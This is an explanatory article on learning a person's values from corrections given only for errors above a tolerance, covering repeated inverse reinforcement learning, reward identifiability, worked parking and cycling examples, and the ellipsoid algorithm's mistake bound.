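# Learning Human Values from Corrections Given Only for Large Errors

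## What does it mean to correct a machine only when its error is large enough?

Learning from corrections is a branch of machine learning in which a person supervises a machine and steps in when it does something wrong. The machine starts without a description of what the person values, and each correction is evidence about those values. Supervisors usually let small errors go, because objecting takes effort or because they don't notice them, and react only when something goes badly enough. Mathematical models of this behavior set a margin. The supervisor corrects errors that make the outcome worse for them by more than the margin, and doesn't correct smaller ones.

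Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this rule into a formal problem. The margin is the tolerance, ε, and most of what follows depends on exactly what the person compares with ε.

### States, policies and values

The problem uses the standard model of step-by-step decisions, the Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state s (say, the positions of a car and the cars around it) and the machine picks an action a (such as steering left or braking). The state and action determine the probability of each possible next state, P(s′ | s, a). Earlier states and actions don't affect this probability, which is why *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the state "a sufficient summary of the past". A policy π assigns an action a = π(s) to every state s.

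A reward function assigns each state a number for how much the person values being there. Amin and colleagues build it from two parts:

Y(s) = θ*(s) + R(s)

R is the task's own reward, which the learner knows. θ* stands for what the person cares about in every task, and the learner has to learn it.

Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so a run through states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on is worth

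Y(s₁) + γY(s₂) + γ²Y(s₃) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value, and the effective horizon is roughly 1/(1−γ) = 10 steps.

The value of a state is the average of this sum over chance, written E, when the machine starts in s and follows its policy:

V(s) = (1−γ) · E[Y(s₁) + γY(s₂) + γ²Y(s₃) + …]

The factor 1−γ brings the total back to the scale of one step's reward, so a value of 0.5 means about half a unit per step. The action value is the value of taking action a now and following the policy from then on:

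Q(s, a) = (1−γ) · E[Y(s₁)] + γ · E[V(s₁)]

V*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy, and Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in s and following the best policy afterwards.

### From one observed task to a sequence

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner watches somebody act and infers which reward function would make that behaviour optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the problem, showed that a reward function does this exactly when it satisfies a set of linear inequalities. In every state, the action the person took must have an action value at least as high as that of any alternative. The reward functions that satisfy these inequalities form the candidate set.

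Too many candidate reward functions fit the observed behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so no observed behaviour can rule it out. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that other candidates may imply the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another. For example, somebody who has only watched a driver on empty motorways has no evidence about how that driver treats pedestrians.

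Earlier researchers mostly dealt with this by adding a rule of thumb for choosing one of the many candidate reward functions. That often works for copying the same behaviour in the same surroundings. Amin and colleagues object that such rules do not improve safety, because a reward function can fit everything the person has done so far and still lead to harmful behaviour in a new task.

The remedy in the 2016 paper was to watch the same person, or the same laboratory mouse, in several environments that the learner chooses. Each new environment can reveal differences that the previous ones did not, and if the learner can design environments freely, a few are enough. The machine only sets up the environments and observes optimal behaviour in each one. It does no work of its own, so nobody has to tolerate errors in that work.

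The 2017 paper keeps a setting of that kind, in which the learner chooses the tasks and the person demonstrates in all of them, and adds another in which the machine has a job to do. Amin and colleagues describe a working day in which a person gets coffee, drives to the office and deals with co-workers. Each task has its own goal, but the person brings the same background concerns to all of them, such as health, money, and moral and legal principles. The machine meets the tasks in whatever order they come and does what it currently estimates the person would do. The person demonstrates the right behaviour only when the machine's choice "surprises" them by being worse than their own. The goal is to surprise them as few times as possible.

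"Learning Human Values from Corrections Given Only for Large Errors" presents its approach as a partial answer to a safety problem called reward misspecification, in which a machine pursues the goal its designers wrote down at the expense of what they left out. Detailed goals are tedious and expensive to write, while abstract ones allow behaviour nobody wanted. For example, the designer of a self-driving car can easily write an R that rewards successful parallel parking, but the car could earn the full reward while boxing in the vehicles on either side. Courtesy to other road users is part of θ*, and the car has to learn it from corrections.

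Much depends on the split into θ* and R, which requires that the two parts add together, that the learner know exactly what R is and how the environment works, and that θ* stay the same across all tasks. A person who stops being considerate of other drivers when running late would violate the last condition, unless the state description includes how late they are.

### The protocol

With tasks arriving from outside, each round goes as follows.

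1. A task arrives. It consists of an environment (where things start, and how actions change the state) and a task reward R. The learner knows all of this. The sequence may be arbitrary, even hostile.
2. The learner proposes a policy.
3. The person compares it with the best policy for the task, judging both by θ* + R. The loss is the value of the best policy minus the value of the proposed one, each averaged over the possible starting states.
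4. If the loss is within ε, the person says nothing. If it exceeds ε, the round counts as a mistake and the person reveals the best policy.
5. After a correction, the learner uses it to narrow the candidate set. Then the next task arrives.

The learner never sees the size of the loss. It sees whether a correction came and, if so, what the correction contained.

A full policy includes instructions for states that the machine may never reach, so Amin and colleagues ask the person only for the best policy's occupancy, which is the share of discounted time it spends in each state. Occupancy also gives the loss a simple form. For each state, the best policy's share of time minus the proposed policy's share is multiplied by the reward θ*(s) + R(s), and the loss is the sum of these products.

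Suppose every state in the parking task is worth 0 except "neighbour boxed in", which is worth −1, and the best policy never enters that state. With a tolerance of ε = 0.1, a policy that spends 5 per cent of its discounted time boxing the neighbour in has a loss of 0.05 and passes. At 15 per cent, the loss is 0.15 and the person objects. Because the tolerance applies to an average, a policy can do something the person would hate and still pass, provided it does so rarely enough.

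### A whole policy or a single action

To judge a whole policy, the person has to know what the machine would do in every situation that might come up. Someone standing on the pavement sees one parking manoeuvre. The reward on a single run depends partly on luck, and Amin and colleagues accept that one run generally cannot settle whether the policy behind it is good. They therefore give a second version of the rule, in which the person checks actions one at a time. Taking action a in state s is an error if

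Q*(s, a) < V*(s) − ε

The left side assumes perfect behaviour after a, so the rule counts only the loss from the action itself, not from anything the machine does later. A machine that makes such an error in s always has a policy whose value at s is more than ε below the best possible, because after taking a it can do no better than the best policy would. The converse is false, because a policy can lose more than ε in total through several actions that each lose at most ε.

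*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) studies the single-action form in robotics. It simulates a supervisor who steps in with a probability of, for example, 0.95 when the supervisor's own action would be better than the machine's by more than ε, and with probability 0.05 otherwise. The machine's error is therefore measured against what this supervisor would have done, which may be much worse than the best action. A separate value function scores both actions, so the simulated supervisor can recognise bad actions without being able to choose good ones.

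The numbers in the two papers are not directly comparable. Luo and colleagues leave out the factor 1−γ when they compute values, so at γ = 0.99 a tolerance of 0.1 on their scale equals 0.001 on the scale of Amin and colleagues. It is also unclear whether people apply a threshold to single actions at all. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) observed that participants tended to intervene when a robot's progress had stalled over several steps.

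### What a correction contains

In the 2017 protocol, the person responds to a mistake by showing the best choice. If they demonstrate a single run instead of giving a policy, Amin and colleagues require the run to begin in the state where the machine erred. A demonstration from the start of the task might never reach that state, and so might give no information about the mistake. It might even earn less reward than the machine's own run, because selecting runs in which someone noticed an error biases the comparison.

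Producing the best choice is a lot to ask of a supervisor, and much of the related work asks for less. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a common way to work out what weaker corrections are worth. They treat every correction as a choice and list what else the person could have chosen. For a perfectly rational person this gives plain inequalities:

- A demonstration is a choice among all possible runs, so θ* + R must rank it at least as high as every one of them.
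- An improved run is a choice between that run and the machine's. It yields one inequality, and some third run may be better than both.
- Switching the machine off is a choice between letting it carry on and having it stay where it is for the rest of the task. The learner can conclude that standing still was no worse than what was coming.

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) presents a theory of learning from users' improvements to a machine's choices. For example, if a search engine shows results in the order A, B, C, D and the user clicks on B and D, the clicks suggest that the user would have preferred B, D, A, C, though an even better order probably exists. To test such inferences, Shivaswamy and Joachims used records of 16 students answering ten questions with Google, and independent assessors ranked the results. The order inferred from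 clicks was better than the original for about 60 per cent of queries and worse for about 10 per cent. The theory assumes that an improvement closes at least some fraction α of the gap between the machine's choice and the best one, with an allowance for violations, and does not use a tolerance.

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang (2026) interprets physical corrections to robots just as cautiously. The study uses 876 corrections from 120 people and assumes that each was better than what the robot was about to do, but not that it was the best the person could imagine.

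The weakest correction is an emergency stop. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) explains that a stop means a behaviour should not continue, but leaves open what the machine should do instead. There can be good reasons to rely only on this limited information. Luo and colleagues imagine a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that learned to copy the braking would learn the wrong lesson, since the useful evidence is that something had already gone wrong some seconds earlier. Their method therefore penalises the step just before an intervention and does not assume that the supervisor's action was good.

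The tolerance makes some of these corrections more informative than the inequalities alone suggest. If the person reacts only to losses above ε and reveals the best choice, the learner can conclude that this choice beats its own by more than ε. If the person instead offers an improved choice, it may be only slightly better than the learner's, but if it closes a fraction α of the gap to the best option, the margin is at least αε. If the person stops the learner without offering an alternative in a task with many options, the learner can infer that some option was more than ε better, but not which one.

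### Is the check a fair demand?

Under the protocol, the person must evaluate every proposal and give a demonstration after a mistake. Amin and colleagues defend the evaluation requirement on two grounds. First, the learner needs only a yes or no on whether the loss exceeds ε, not the loss's exact size. Second, if a policy is suboptimal but the person fails to realise it, then "arguably it should not be treated as a mistake".

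The point about yes and no holds for reporting a judgment but less so for making one, because a person who answers honestly still has to form some idea of how good the best policy would have been. Luo and colleagues argue that, for many problems, detecting a mistake is easier than correcting it optimally. This supports asking people to evaluate behaviour, but it counts against the other half of the protocol, which requires them to produce the optimal behaviour on demand.

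The argument that an unnoticed error is not a mistake is harder to accept, because the paper starts from a concern about unsafe machines, and redefining an error the supervisor missed does not remove the harm it causes. The argument holds up better for the learning itself. The algorithm changes its candidate set only after a correction, so an error the person misses puts nothing false into it. But the absence of a correction guarantees a loss within ε only if the supervisor catches every loss above ε. The authors also expect the supervisor's duty to end at some point, since a machine that has identified θ* closely enough no longer needs anyone to check it.

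### An example with one unknown weight

The simplest case has a single unknown number. Let θ* = 0.28, and suppose the learner knows only that θ* lies between −1 and 1. In every task the learner either acts, which is worth θ* + R, or abstains, which is worth 0. The tolerance is ε = 0.1. The learner keeps an interval of possible values for θ*, uses the midpoint as its estimate, and acts when the midpoint plus R is positive. Amin and colleagues use choices of the same form in one of their proofs.

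| Task reward R | Midpoint | Learner's choice | True worth of acting | Loss | Response | Interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | abstain | 0.08 | 0.08 | silence | −1 to 1 |
| −0.1 | 0 | abstain | 0.18 | 0.18 | correction | 0.2 to 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.6 | act | −0.22 | 0.22 | correction | 0.2 to 0.4 |

When R = −0.2, the learner makes the wrong choice. Acting would have gained the person 0.08, but that is within the tolerance, so nobody corrects the learner. This learner infers nothing from the lack of a correction, although it could.

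When R = −0.1, the same choice is worse than acting by 0.18, so the person corrects it. The correction implies that acting was better by more than 0.1. This means θ* − 0.1 is above 0.1, so θ* is above 0.2. The midpoint moves to 0.6.

That is now far too high, and when R = −0.5 the learner acts when it should have abstained. The correction implies that acting was worse than doing nothing by more than 0.1, so θ* − 0.5 < −0.1 and θ* < 0.4. With only two options, an objection alone would have been as informative here as a demonstration, since rejecting one option identifies the other as correct.

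The midpoint is now 0.3. The learner can still choose wrongly, but only when R is between −0.3 and −0.28, where the two options differ by at most 0.02. No later task can therefore lead to a correction. The same would be true for any θ* between 0.2 and 0.4, because these values are all within 0.1 of the midpoint.

The machine needed to know ε to learn this much. Without it, the machine could have inferred from the two corrections only that θ* lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The midpoint of that interval is also 0.3, so the machine would behave identically from then on, but it could not tell that the corrections were over. In either case, it keeps using 0.3 for a weight that is really 0.28.

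## What can be learned about a person's values when small errors go uncorrected?

The learner in the last example finished with a small, harmless error in its one weight. When θ* covers many states, much larger errors can remain. Some differences between an estimate and θ* could never change a choice in any task, while others would change choices in tasks the learner has not yet encountered.

### Reward functions that agree in every task

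Amin and Singh use the term "representational unidentifiability" for cases where two reward functions express the same preferences in different ways. They use "experimental unidentifiability" for cases where the functions imply different behaviour in some tasks, but not in those observed so far. The learner is missing information about the person only in the second case.

Adding the same number to every state's reward does not change the ranking of policies. A policy's shares of discounted time sum to 1, so adding 5 to every reward raises every policy's value by exactly 5. In the 2016 setting, which has no task rewards, multiplying every reward by the same positive number also preserves the ranking. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) therefore describe the same preferences, since subtracting 1 from each reward in the first set and dividing by 3 gives the second.

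Known task rewards remove the ambiguity about the scale of a person's values. Suppose one driver values "neighbour boxed in" at −0.4, another values it at −0.8, and both value everything else at 0. Without a task reward, neither ever boxes anyone in. If a task adds a reward of R = 0.6 for ending up in that state, the total is 0.2 for the first driver and −0.2 for the second, so only the first boxes the neighbour in. Because the learner knows R, it can tell from how a driver parks whether that driver's value is above or below −0.6.

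Amin and colleagues call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if, in every possible task, adding either one to the task reward R produces the same set of optimal policies. Their Proposition 1 states that this happens exactly when the two functions differ by the same constant in every state. The argument about adding 5 shows that functions differing by a constant are equivalent. To prove the converse, suppose θ − θ′ is smaller in some state i than in some state j. If the task reward is R = −θ′, the total reward under θ′ is 0 in every state, so every policy is optimal. Under θ, the total reward is θ − θ′, which is lower in i than in j. If the environment lets a person in i either stay there or move to j and remain there, staying is a mistake under θ but optimal under θ′, so the two functions are not equivalent.

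A learner can therefore set the reward of one reference state to 0 and measure the rewards of all other states relative to it, so any remaining uncertainty is about the person.

This result depends on attaching rewards to states. If rewards can depend on the whole step from s to s′, more changes to them are harmless. One is potential shaping, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes along with many other transformations. It assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every step. After discounting, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so the total over a whole run changes only by −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can influence.

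### Why a single task is never enough

Amin and Singh illustrate experimental unidentifiability with a grid of squares separated by walls. From every square, the person takes a shortest path to a square x and stays there. They may value only x, or they may also value a square y, though less than x, and pass through it whenever a shortest path allows. Both explanations fit every move, so watching the person longer in this maze can't show which is right.

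Moving the maze's walls can reveal how the person values y relative to x. In one rearranged maze, the person's route shows that y has some value. In another, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the person settles for y. If those are the only two valuable squares and γ = 0.8, an exact choice of y at 4 steps over x at 11 implies that y is worth at least 0.8⁷ of x, or about a fifth.

Amin and Singh also measured how inaccurate reward estimates from a single task can be. On 10 × 10 grids, they gave one square a reward of 10, five squares a reward of 1, and the rest 0. They generated 100 random mazes and, in each one, tried many settings of a standard rule for choosing among the candidate reward functions. Even with the best combination of maze and setting, the estimated reward for some square was off by more than 5.

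A person's values are easier to infer if the person makes occasional mistakes than if they make none. Many researchers now assume that people choose better actions more often, but not always, so the frequency of each choice indicates how strongly they prefer it. Even then, behaviour in one environment determines a reward function over states and actions only up to potential shaping, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this limit to very general sets of states and actions, including continuous ones.

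Observing behaviour under varied conditions also helps to identify the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to an additive constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test, based on transition probabilities, for whether two environments differ enough. They do if adding a constant is the only potential shaping of the reward that leaves behaviour unchanged in both.

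### The best case: a learner that chooses its tasks

Theorem 1 in the 2017 paper applies to a learner that designs every task and always sees what the person would do. In searching for θ*, this learner reaches an accuracy of ε in every state after O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations, so the number needed grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of 1/ε.

The construction uses one simple environment throughout. In every state s except the reference state, the person can either stay in s or go to the reference state, which nobody ever leaves. The starting state is random. Staying in s is worth θ*(s) + R(s) per step, and leaving is worth 0. The person's occupancy shows which they chose, because someone who leaves immediately spends no time in s. (Rewards and occupancy count from the first move onwards.)

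Each demonstration therefore shows, for every state at once, whether θ*(s) is above or below −R(s). The learner sets −R(s) to the midpoint of the interval it still considers possible for that state, so each demonstration halves the interval. For example, θ* might be −0.6 for "neighbour boxed in" and 0.3 for "parked in the shade".

| Demonstration | R, boxed in | Person's choice | Interval | R, shade | Person's choice | Interval |
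|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | leave | −1 to 0 | 0 | stay | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | leave | −1 to −0.5 | −0.5 | leave | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | stay | −0.75 to −0.5 | −0.25 | stay | 0.25 to 0.5 |

After k demonstrations, every midpoint is within 2⁻ᵏ of the true value. Seven demonstrations are enough for an accuracy of 0.01, regardless of the number of states.

The 2016 paper uses a similar method without task rewards. The learner first finds the person's best and worst states with a knockout tournament, in which the person chooses between pairs of states. It then has the person choose between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the person is nearly indifferent. This takes O(log(d/ε)) demonstrations for d states. It determines every reward relative to those of the best and worst states, which is the most that can be learned without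 an external scale.

Theorem 1 is a benchmark, and it would not hold if the supervisor tolerated small errors. In the third demonstration, staying in the shade is better than leaving by only 0.05. A person who always demonstrates reveals that preference, but a supervisor with a tolerance of ε = 0.1 would not correct the wrong choice. Asking about many states at once hides larger errors too. With 100 possible starting states, each has a weight of one hundredth in the loss, so a wrong choice in one of them adds at most 0.02 to the loss in these tasks. The learner could be completely wrong about several states without being corrected.

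### When other people choose the tasks

In the correction protocol, the learner does not choose its tasks, and Amin and colleagues point out that it can therefore fail to identify θ*. Suppose it faces the same environment every day, with R = 0. It errs once, sees the best policy and copies it from then on. It never needs another correction, and it learns no more about θ* than it could from watching a single task.

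Proposition 2 shows that if no possible task could draw another correction, however the learner breaks ties, then the learner's estimate is within ε of θ* in every coordinate.

The proof treats each policy as an option with a list of amounts, one for each feature the person cares about (for an ordinary task, the shares of time in each state). An option's value is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by its weight in θ* + R. Write c for the learner's estimate and suppose that it is off by more than ε in coordinate j. Somebody could then set the following task:

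- The task reward is R = −c, so that by the learner's reckoning every weight is exactly 0.
- One option contains nothing at all.
- The other option contains one unit of feature j.

The learner considers the two options equal and may choose either. If cⱼ differs from θ*ⱼ by more than ε, the second option's true value, θ*ⱼ − cⱼ, is more than ε away from the first option's value of 0, so one of the two choices would draw a correction. Therefore, if no task can draw a correction, cⱼ must be within ε of θ*ⱼ.

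The argument also works without the tie. Because the error is strictly larger than ε, a slight change to R makes the learner prefer the wrong option while keeping the loss above ε.

The converse of the proposition holds only when there is a single unknown weight. An estimate can be within ε everywhere and still draw corrections, because it may overrate the learner's choice by up to ε and underrate the best option by up to ε, giving a loss of up to 2ε. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) proves this limit for a wide class of decision problems. To keep losses to at most 0.1 in all future tasks, a learner should therefore aim for an estimate that is accurate to within 0.05.

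The condition in Proposition 2 concerns all possible tasks, and the learner cannot make it hold because it does not choose its tasks. A year without corrections may mean that the estimate is good, or that the year's tasks never relied on its inaccurate parts. Sometimes the learner can confirm from its candidate set that the condition holds, as in the example with one weight. But if the candidate set is still wide, waiting will narrow it only if demanding tasks happen to arrive.

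### A fixed environment with adjustable rewards

Amin and colleagues consider a case between full control and none, in which the learner must work in one fixed environment but may choose the task reward. A driving instructor is in a similar position if they can't change the roads but can tell the pupil to hurry, to save fuel or to keep to the left.

Some of a person's values may be impossible to learn, whatever rewards the learner picks. If every route through a town passes exactly one school, no choice of route can show how much the person minds passing schools. If every extra minute of noise comes with an extra minute of delay, the learner can find out how bad the two are together but not how bad each is on its own. In general, if some weighted sum of the features is the same for all options, the learner cannot find the component of θ* along those weights.

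Near-invisibility is a problem as well, and the authors measure it with a number they call the spread. Subtract the average option from every option. Along any direction, add up the squares of what is left. The spread is the square root of the smallest total over all directions, so it describes how much the options differ in the respect in which they differ least. Theorem 4 considers K options over d features with a spread above 0. For a suitable choice of task rewards and tie-breaks, O(d² log(d/ε)) rounds bring every coordinate of the estimate to within

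ε · √((K−1)/2) / spread

of θ*. The proof again sets R = −c, so that all options look equal to the learner. If the estimate is far off and the options vary in every direction, some pair of them must truly differ by more than ε, and taking the worse one draws a correction. The limit on the number of corrections comes from the ellipsoid algorithm, the subject of the next section.

Suppose there are two features, the share of time spent in slow traffic and the share spent passing close to cyclists, with ε = 0.1 and three options: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The spread of the options is about 0.58, and the theorem guarantees that the error in the learned weights is at most about 0.17. If nobody on these roads can spend more than a tenth of the time near cyclists, the last option becomes (0, 0.1). The spread then falls to about 0.07 and the guaranteed limit on the error rises to about 1.4, which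 is nearly useless for a weight between −1 and 1. Large errors really can persist in this case, because if the learner has the traffic weight exactly right, an error of 1 in the cyclist weight can never make a choice more than 0.1 worse, so it can go uncorrected forever.

The number of policies, K, can be so large that the guarantee becomes useless. Amin and colleagues note that the theorem also holds for any subset of the policies, so one can apply it to a few very different ones.

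The theorem also proves only that a successful sequence exists, without giving the learner a way to find it. The learner knows c and can set R = −c itself, but it doesn't know which of the tied options is the bad one. It could try several diverse ones in turn. Either the supervisor corrects one of them, or all of them are within ε of the best and the estimate already meets the guarantee. This takes more rounds, and it works only if the supervisor catches every loss above ε.

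### A value that has never had high stakes

The cyclist weight shows how a learner can be wrong about something important and never detect the error. Suppose the person's true weight for passing close to cyclists is −0.8 and the car's estimate is +0.2, with all other weights correct. The car's estimate implies that the person mildly likes passing close to cyclists.

An estimated weight can have the wrong sign because two features happened to change together in a correction. Suppose the person corrected the car by demonstrating a faster route that also passed more cyclists. The correction doesn't show which feature made the route better, so the learner may raise the weights on both speed and passing cyclists.

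On quiet roads, where close passing can take up at most 10 per cent of the time, the car passes cyclists closely whenever nothing else is at stake. The loss is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the person says nothing. Different task rewards wouldn't prompt a correction either, because the car knows R and adds it correctly, so only the error of 1.0 in its estimate can mislead it. The options differ by at most 0.1 in close passing, so the loss is at most 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1. If close passing never took up more than 5 per cent of the time, even the largest possible error, an estimate of +1 for a true weight of −1, would go uncorrected.

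The car then starts driving on a road beside a busy cycle lane, where close passing can take up 60 per cent of the time. It behaves as it did before, so the loss is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, almost five times the tolerance.

The person now objects and demonstrates keeping a distance. This correction implies that close passing for 60 per cent of the time was worse than none by more than 0.1, so the weight on close passing must be below −0.17, and the learned weight has the right sign from then on. A supervisor who examines the proposed policy before the car sets off can prevent the harm, but one who watches the car drive can object only after it has passed cyclists too closely.

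Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe a similar failure in a learner that sees demonstrations instead of corrections. There are two states, and the person values being in state 1. In the first environment, the next state is random and nobody can influence it. In the second, one action in state 0 changes the odds by a small amount, β. Suppose the learner concludes that the person dislikes state 1, the exact reverse of the truth. This conclusion fits the person's behaviour perfectly in the first environment and, for small β, almost perfectly in the second. But in a third environment, where a person in state 1 can choose to stay or leave, a learner with the reversed reward tends to leave.

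The two environments pass the test for being sufficiently different whenever β is above 0, but that test assumes perfect knowledge of the person's policy. With only a sample of their behaviour, a tiny difference between the environments is little help. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the pass-or-fail test with an angle between the two environments, which plays roughly the same role for pairs of environments as the spread does for options. In simulations of a windy grid, they learned a reward from two sets of demonstrations, one under a north wind and one under an east wind, and then tested it under a south wind. Stronger winds made the training environments more different, and the learned reward transferred better.

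Their guarantee relies on people sometimes choosing worse actions, in proportions that reflect how much worse those actions are. It weakens as the choices become more consistent, so it doesn't carry over directly to a perfectly rational supervisor. The threshold rule provides no such proportions, because the supervisor stays silent whether the loss is 0.01 or 0.09.

### When acting well is enough

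A machine can be useful without identifying θ*. The learner that copied one demonstration in an unchanging task behaved perfectly without knowing θ*. Skalse and colleagues make this point precise with the idea of ambiguity tolerance. Uncertainty about the reward is harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the evidence gives the same result for that purpose. They find that most common kinds of evidence are sufficient for choosing a best policy in one fixed environment, even though few determine the reward.

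*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) defines alignment by behaviour for the same reason. A robot is ε-value aligned in an environment if, from every state, its policy is within ε of the best under the person's reward function, though its own reward function may be quite different. This definition is stricter than the correction protocol, which averages over starting states.

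Checking for alignment can also be easier than learning values. Brown and colleagues prove that observing a robot in two specially designed environments can be enough to verify its alignment across an infinite family of tasks, whereas the number of queries needed to learn the reward grows logarithmically with the accuracy. The result assumes that the robot optimises some reward function and that the tester can build the environments, so a supervisor who only corrects errors as they arise cannot use this test.

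The difference between acting well and knowing θ* starts to matter when tasks change. The stakes may rise, as they did beside the cycle lane, or actions may begin to have different consequences. Skalse and colleagues prove a severe result about changed consequences when rewards depend on where a step leads. If braking on a wet road is equally likely to end in a clean stop or a skid, the learner may be able to work out only the average reward of braking, for example 0. That average fits a reward of 0 for both outcomes, but it also fits +10 for the stop and −10 for the skid. On ice, where nine attempts in ten end in a skid, braking is worth 0 under the first reward function and −8 under the second. Attaching rewards to states, as Amin and colleagues do, leaves fewer possible reward functions, because the same state can follow many different actions and each action gives the learner another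 equation.

When the supervisor plans to leave also matters. If the supervisor is still checking when the stakes rise, an unidentified weight leads to one bad proposal, which the supervisor corrects. After the supervisor leaves, no one corrects the car, so it keeps passing cyclists closely for as long as it drives beside the cycle lane.

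## How many corrections are needed when the tasks come in any order?

A learner that has no say over its tasks may never find out what the person values, but it doesn't have to go on needing corrections forever. Amin and colleagues prove this for every possible sequence of tasks, including one that an opponent makes up along the way to catch the learner out. Their Theorem 2 is a mistake bound, an upper limit on the total number of corrections, however many tasks arrive. With d unknown weights, each between −1 and 1, their learner needs at most

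2d(d+1) · ln(4√d/ε)

corrections. For ten weights, this comes to 1,064 corrections at ε = 0.1 and 1,571 at ε = 0.01. The limit says nothing about when they come. The person might make the last of them in the first month, or after twenty years of silence.

### Tasks as choices among vectors

Let the vector x list a policy's occupancy of each state. The policy's value, its rewards weighted by these shares of time, is then the dot product

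(θ* + R) · x

The environment determines only which vectors x are available. The learner has to pick the one whose dot product with θ* is largest, without knowing θ*.

The reference state has a reward of 0, so its entry can be left out once the task reward is also measured relative to that state. The remaining d entries, one fewer than the number of states, add up to at most 1.

The list of options can be enormous. An environment with 50 states and two actions has 2⁵⁰ policies, more than a thousand trillion. The mistake bound does not depend on this number. The learner also never has to write out the list, because finding the best policy for a known reward in a known environment is an ordinary planning problem.

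A large number of states would be more serious, because d appears squared in the bound. Amin and colleagues therefore also allow rewards that depend on a few features of each state, such as speed, noise and distance from cyclists. In that case d is the number of features, so it is 10 for a world with a million states and ten features. They divide the feature totals by d to keep the entries of each vector small enough for the proof. This also divides every loss by d, so with ten features, a tolerance of 0.1 on the original scale becomes 0.01, and the limit is 1,571 corrections.

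### The ellipsoid algorithm

The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in d dimensions, that contains every reward function that could still be θ*. The ellipsoid also contains some reward functions that the evidence has ruled out, but it has a simple formula and an obvious centre to use as an estimate.

1. The learner starts with the smallest ellipsoid around all the possible values of θ*. For weights between −1 and 1, this is a ball of radius √d centred on 0.
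2. A task arrives, with its options and its task reward R.
3. The learner acts as if the centre c of the ellipsoid were θ*, and picks the option x with the largest value of (c + R) · x.
4. If the person says nothing, the ellipsoid stays as it is.
5. If the person objects and shows the best option x*, the learner computes the difference v = x* − x. It keeps only the points θ for which (θ − c) · v ≥ 0. This cuts the ellipsoid in half through its centre.
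6. The learner draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half. The centre of the new ellipsoid is its next estimate.

(The paper's own listing leaves R out of step 3, but the proof needs it.)

The ellipsoid method is a standard tool of optimisation, and the monograph *Convex Optimization* (2014) gives formulas for the last step. An ellipsoid consists of the points θ with (θ − c) · H⁻¹(θ − c) ≤ 1, where the matrix H records how far it extends in each direction. For two or more weights, the new centre and matrix are

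c′ = c + Hv / ((d+1) · √(v · Hv))

H′ = d²/(d²−1) · [H − 2/(d+1) · (Hv)(Hv)ᵀ / (v · Hv)]

The centre moves towards the side that the correction favours. The ellipsoid gets narrower in that direction and slightly wider in all the others.

In the parking example, the weights are −0.6 for "neighbour boxed in" and 0.3 for "parked in the shade". The learner starts at c = (0, 0) with a circle of radius 1.41. Option A spends 40 per cent of the time boxing in the neighbour and 10 per cent in the shade, while option B spends 10 and 50 per cent. The task adds 0.5 to the boxed-in state, which is nearest the shops, so R = (0.5, 0).

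| Option | Vector | Value according to the learner | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| B | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The learner picks A. The loss is 0.15, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.1, so the person objects and shows B. The difference is v = (−0.3, 0.4), and the formulas move the centre to (−0.28, 0.38). Both weights now have the right sign. The circle becomes an ellipse with a half-width of 0.94 along v and 1.63 across it, and its area is 77 per cent of the circle's. If the same task came again, the learner would value B at 0.21 and A at 0.12, and would correctly choose B.

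### Why the corrections run out

Each correction shrinks the ellipsoid by at least a fixed factor, but the ellipsoid can never shrink below a certain size, so the number of corrections is limited.

**Each correction shrinks the ellipsoid.** When the person objects, the best option beats the learner's by more than ε, so (θ* + R) · v > ε. The learner had preferred its own option, so (c + R) · v ≤ 0. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

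(θ* − c) · v > ε

The task reward no longer appears in the inequality, so an opponent gains nothing by choosing strange rewards. The inequality also shows that θ* is in the half that the learner keeps.

Amin and colleagues then use the standard result that, after a cut through the centre, the new ellipsoid has at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the volume of the old one. To explain why the volume falls, we can treat the old ellipsoid as a ball, because stretching the space to make it one multiplies all volumes by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. *Convex Optimization* shows that the smallest ellipsoid touching the remaining half-ball at its pole and all around its flat rim has its centre 1/(d+1) of the way from the ball's centre to the pole. It also shows that this ellipsoid's volume is at most e^(−1/(2d)) times the ball's, a slightly stronger result than the proof needs.

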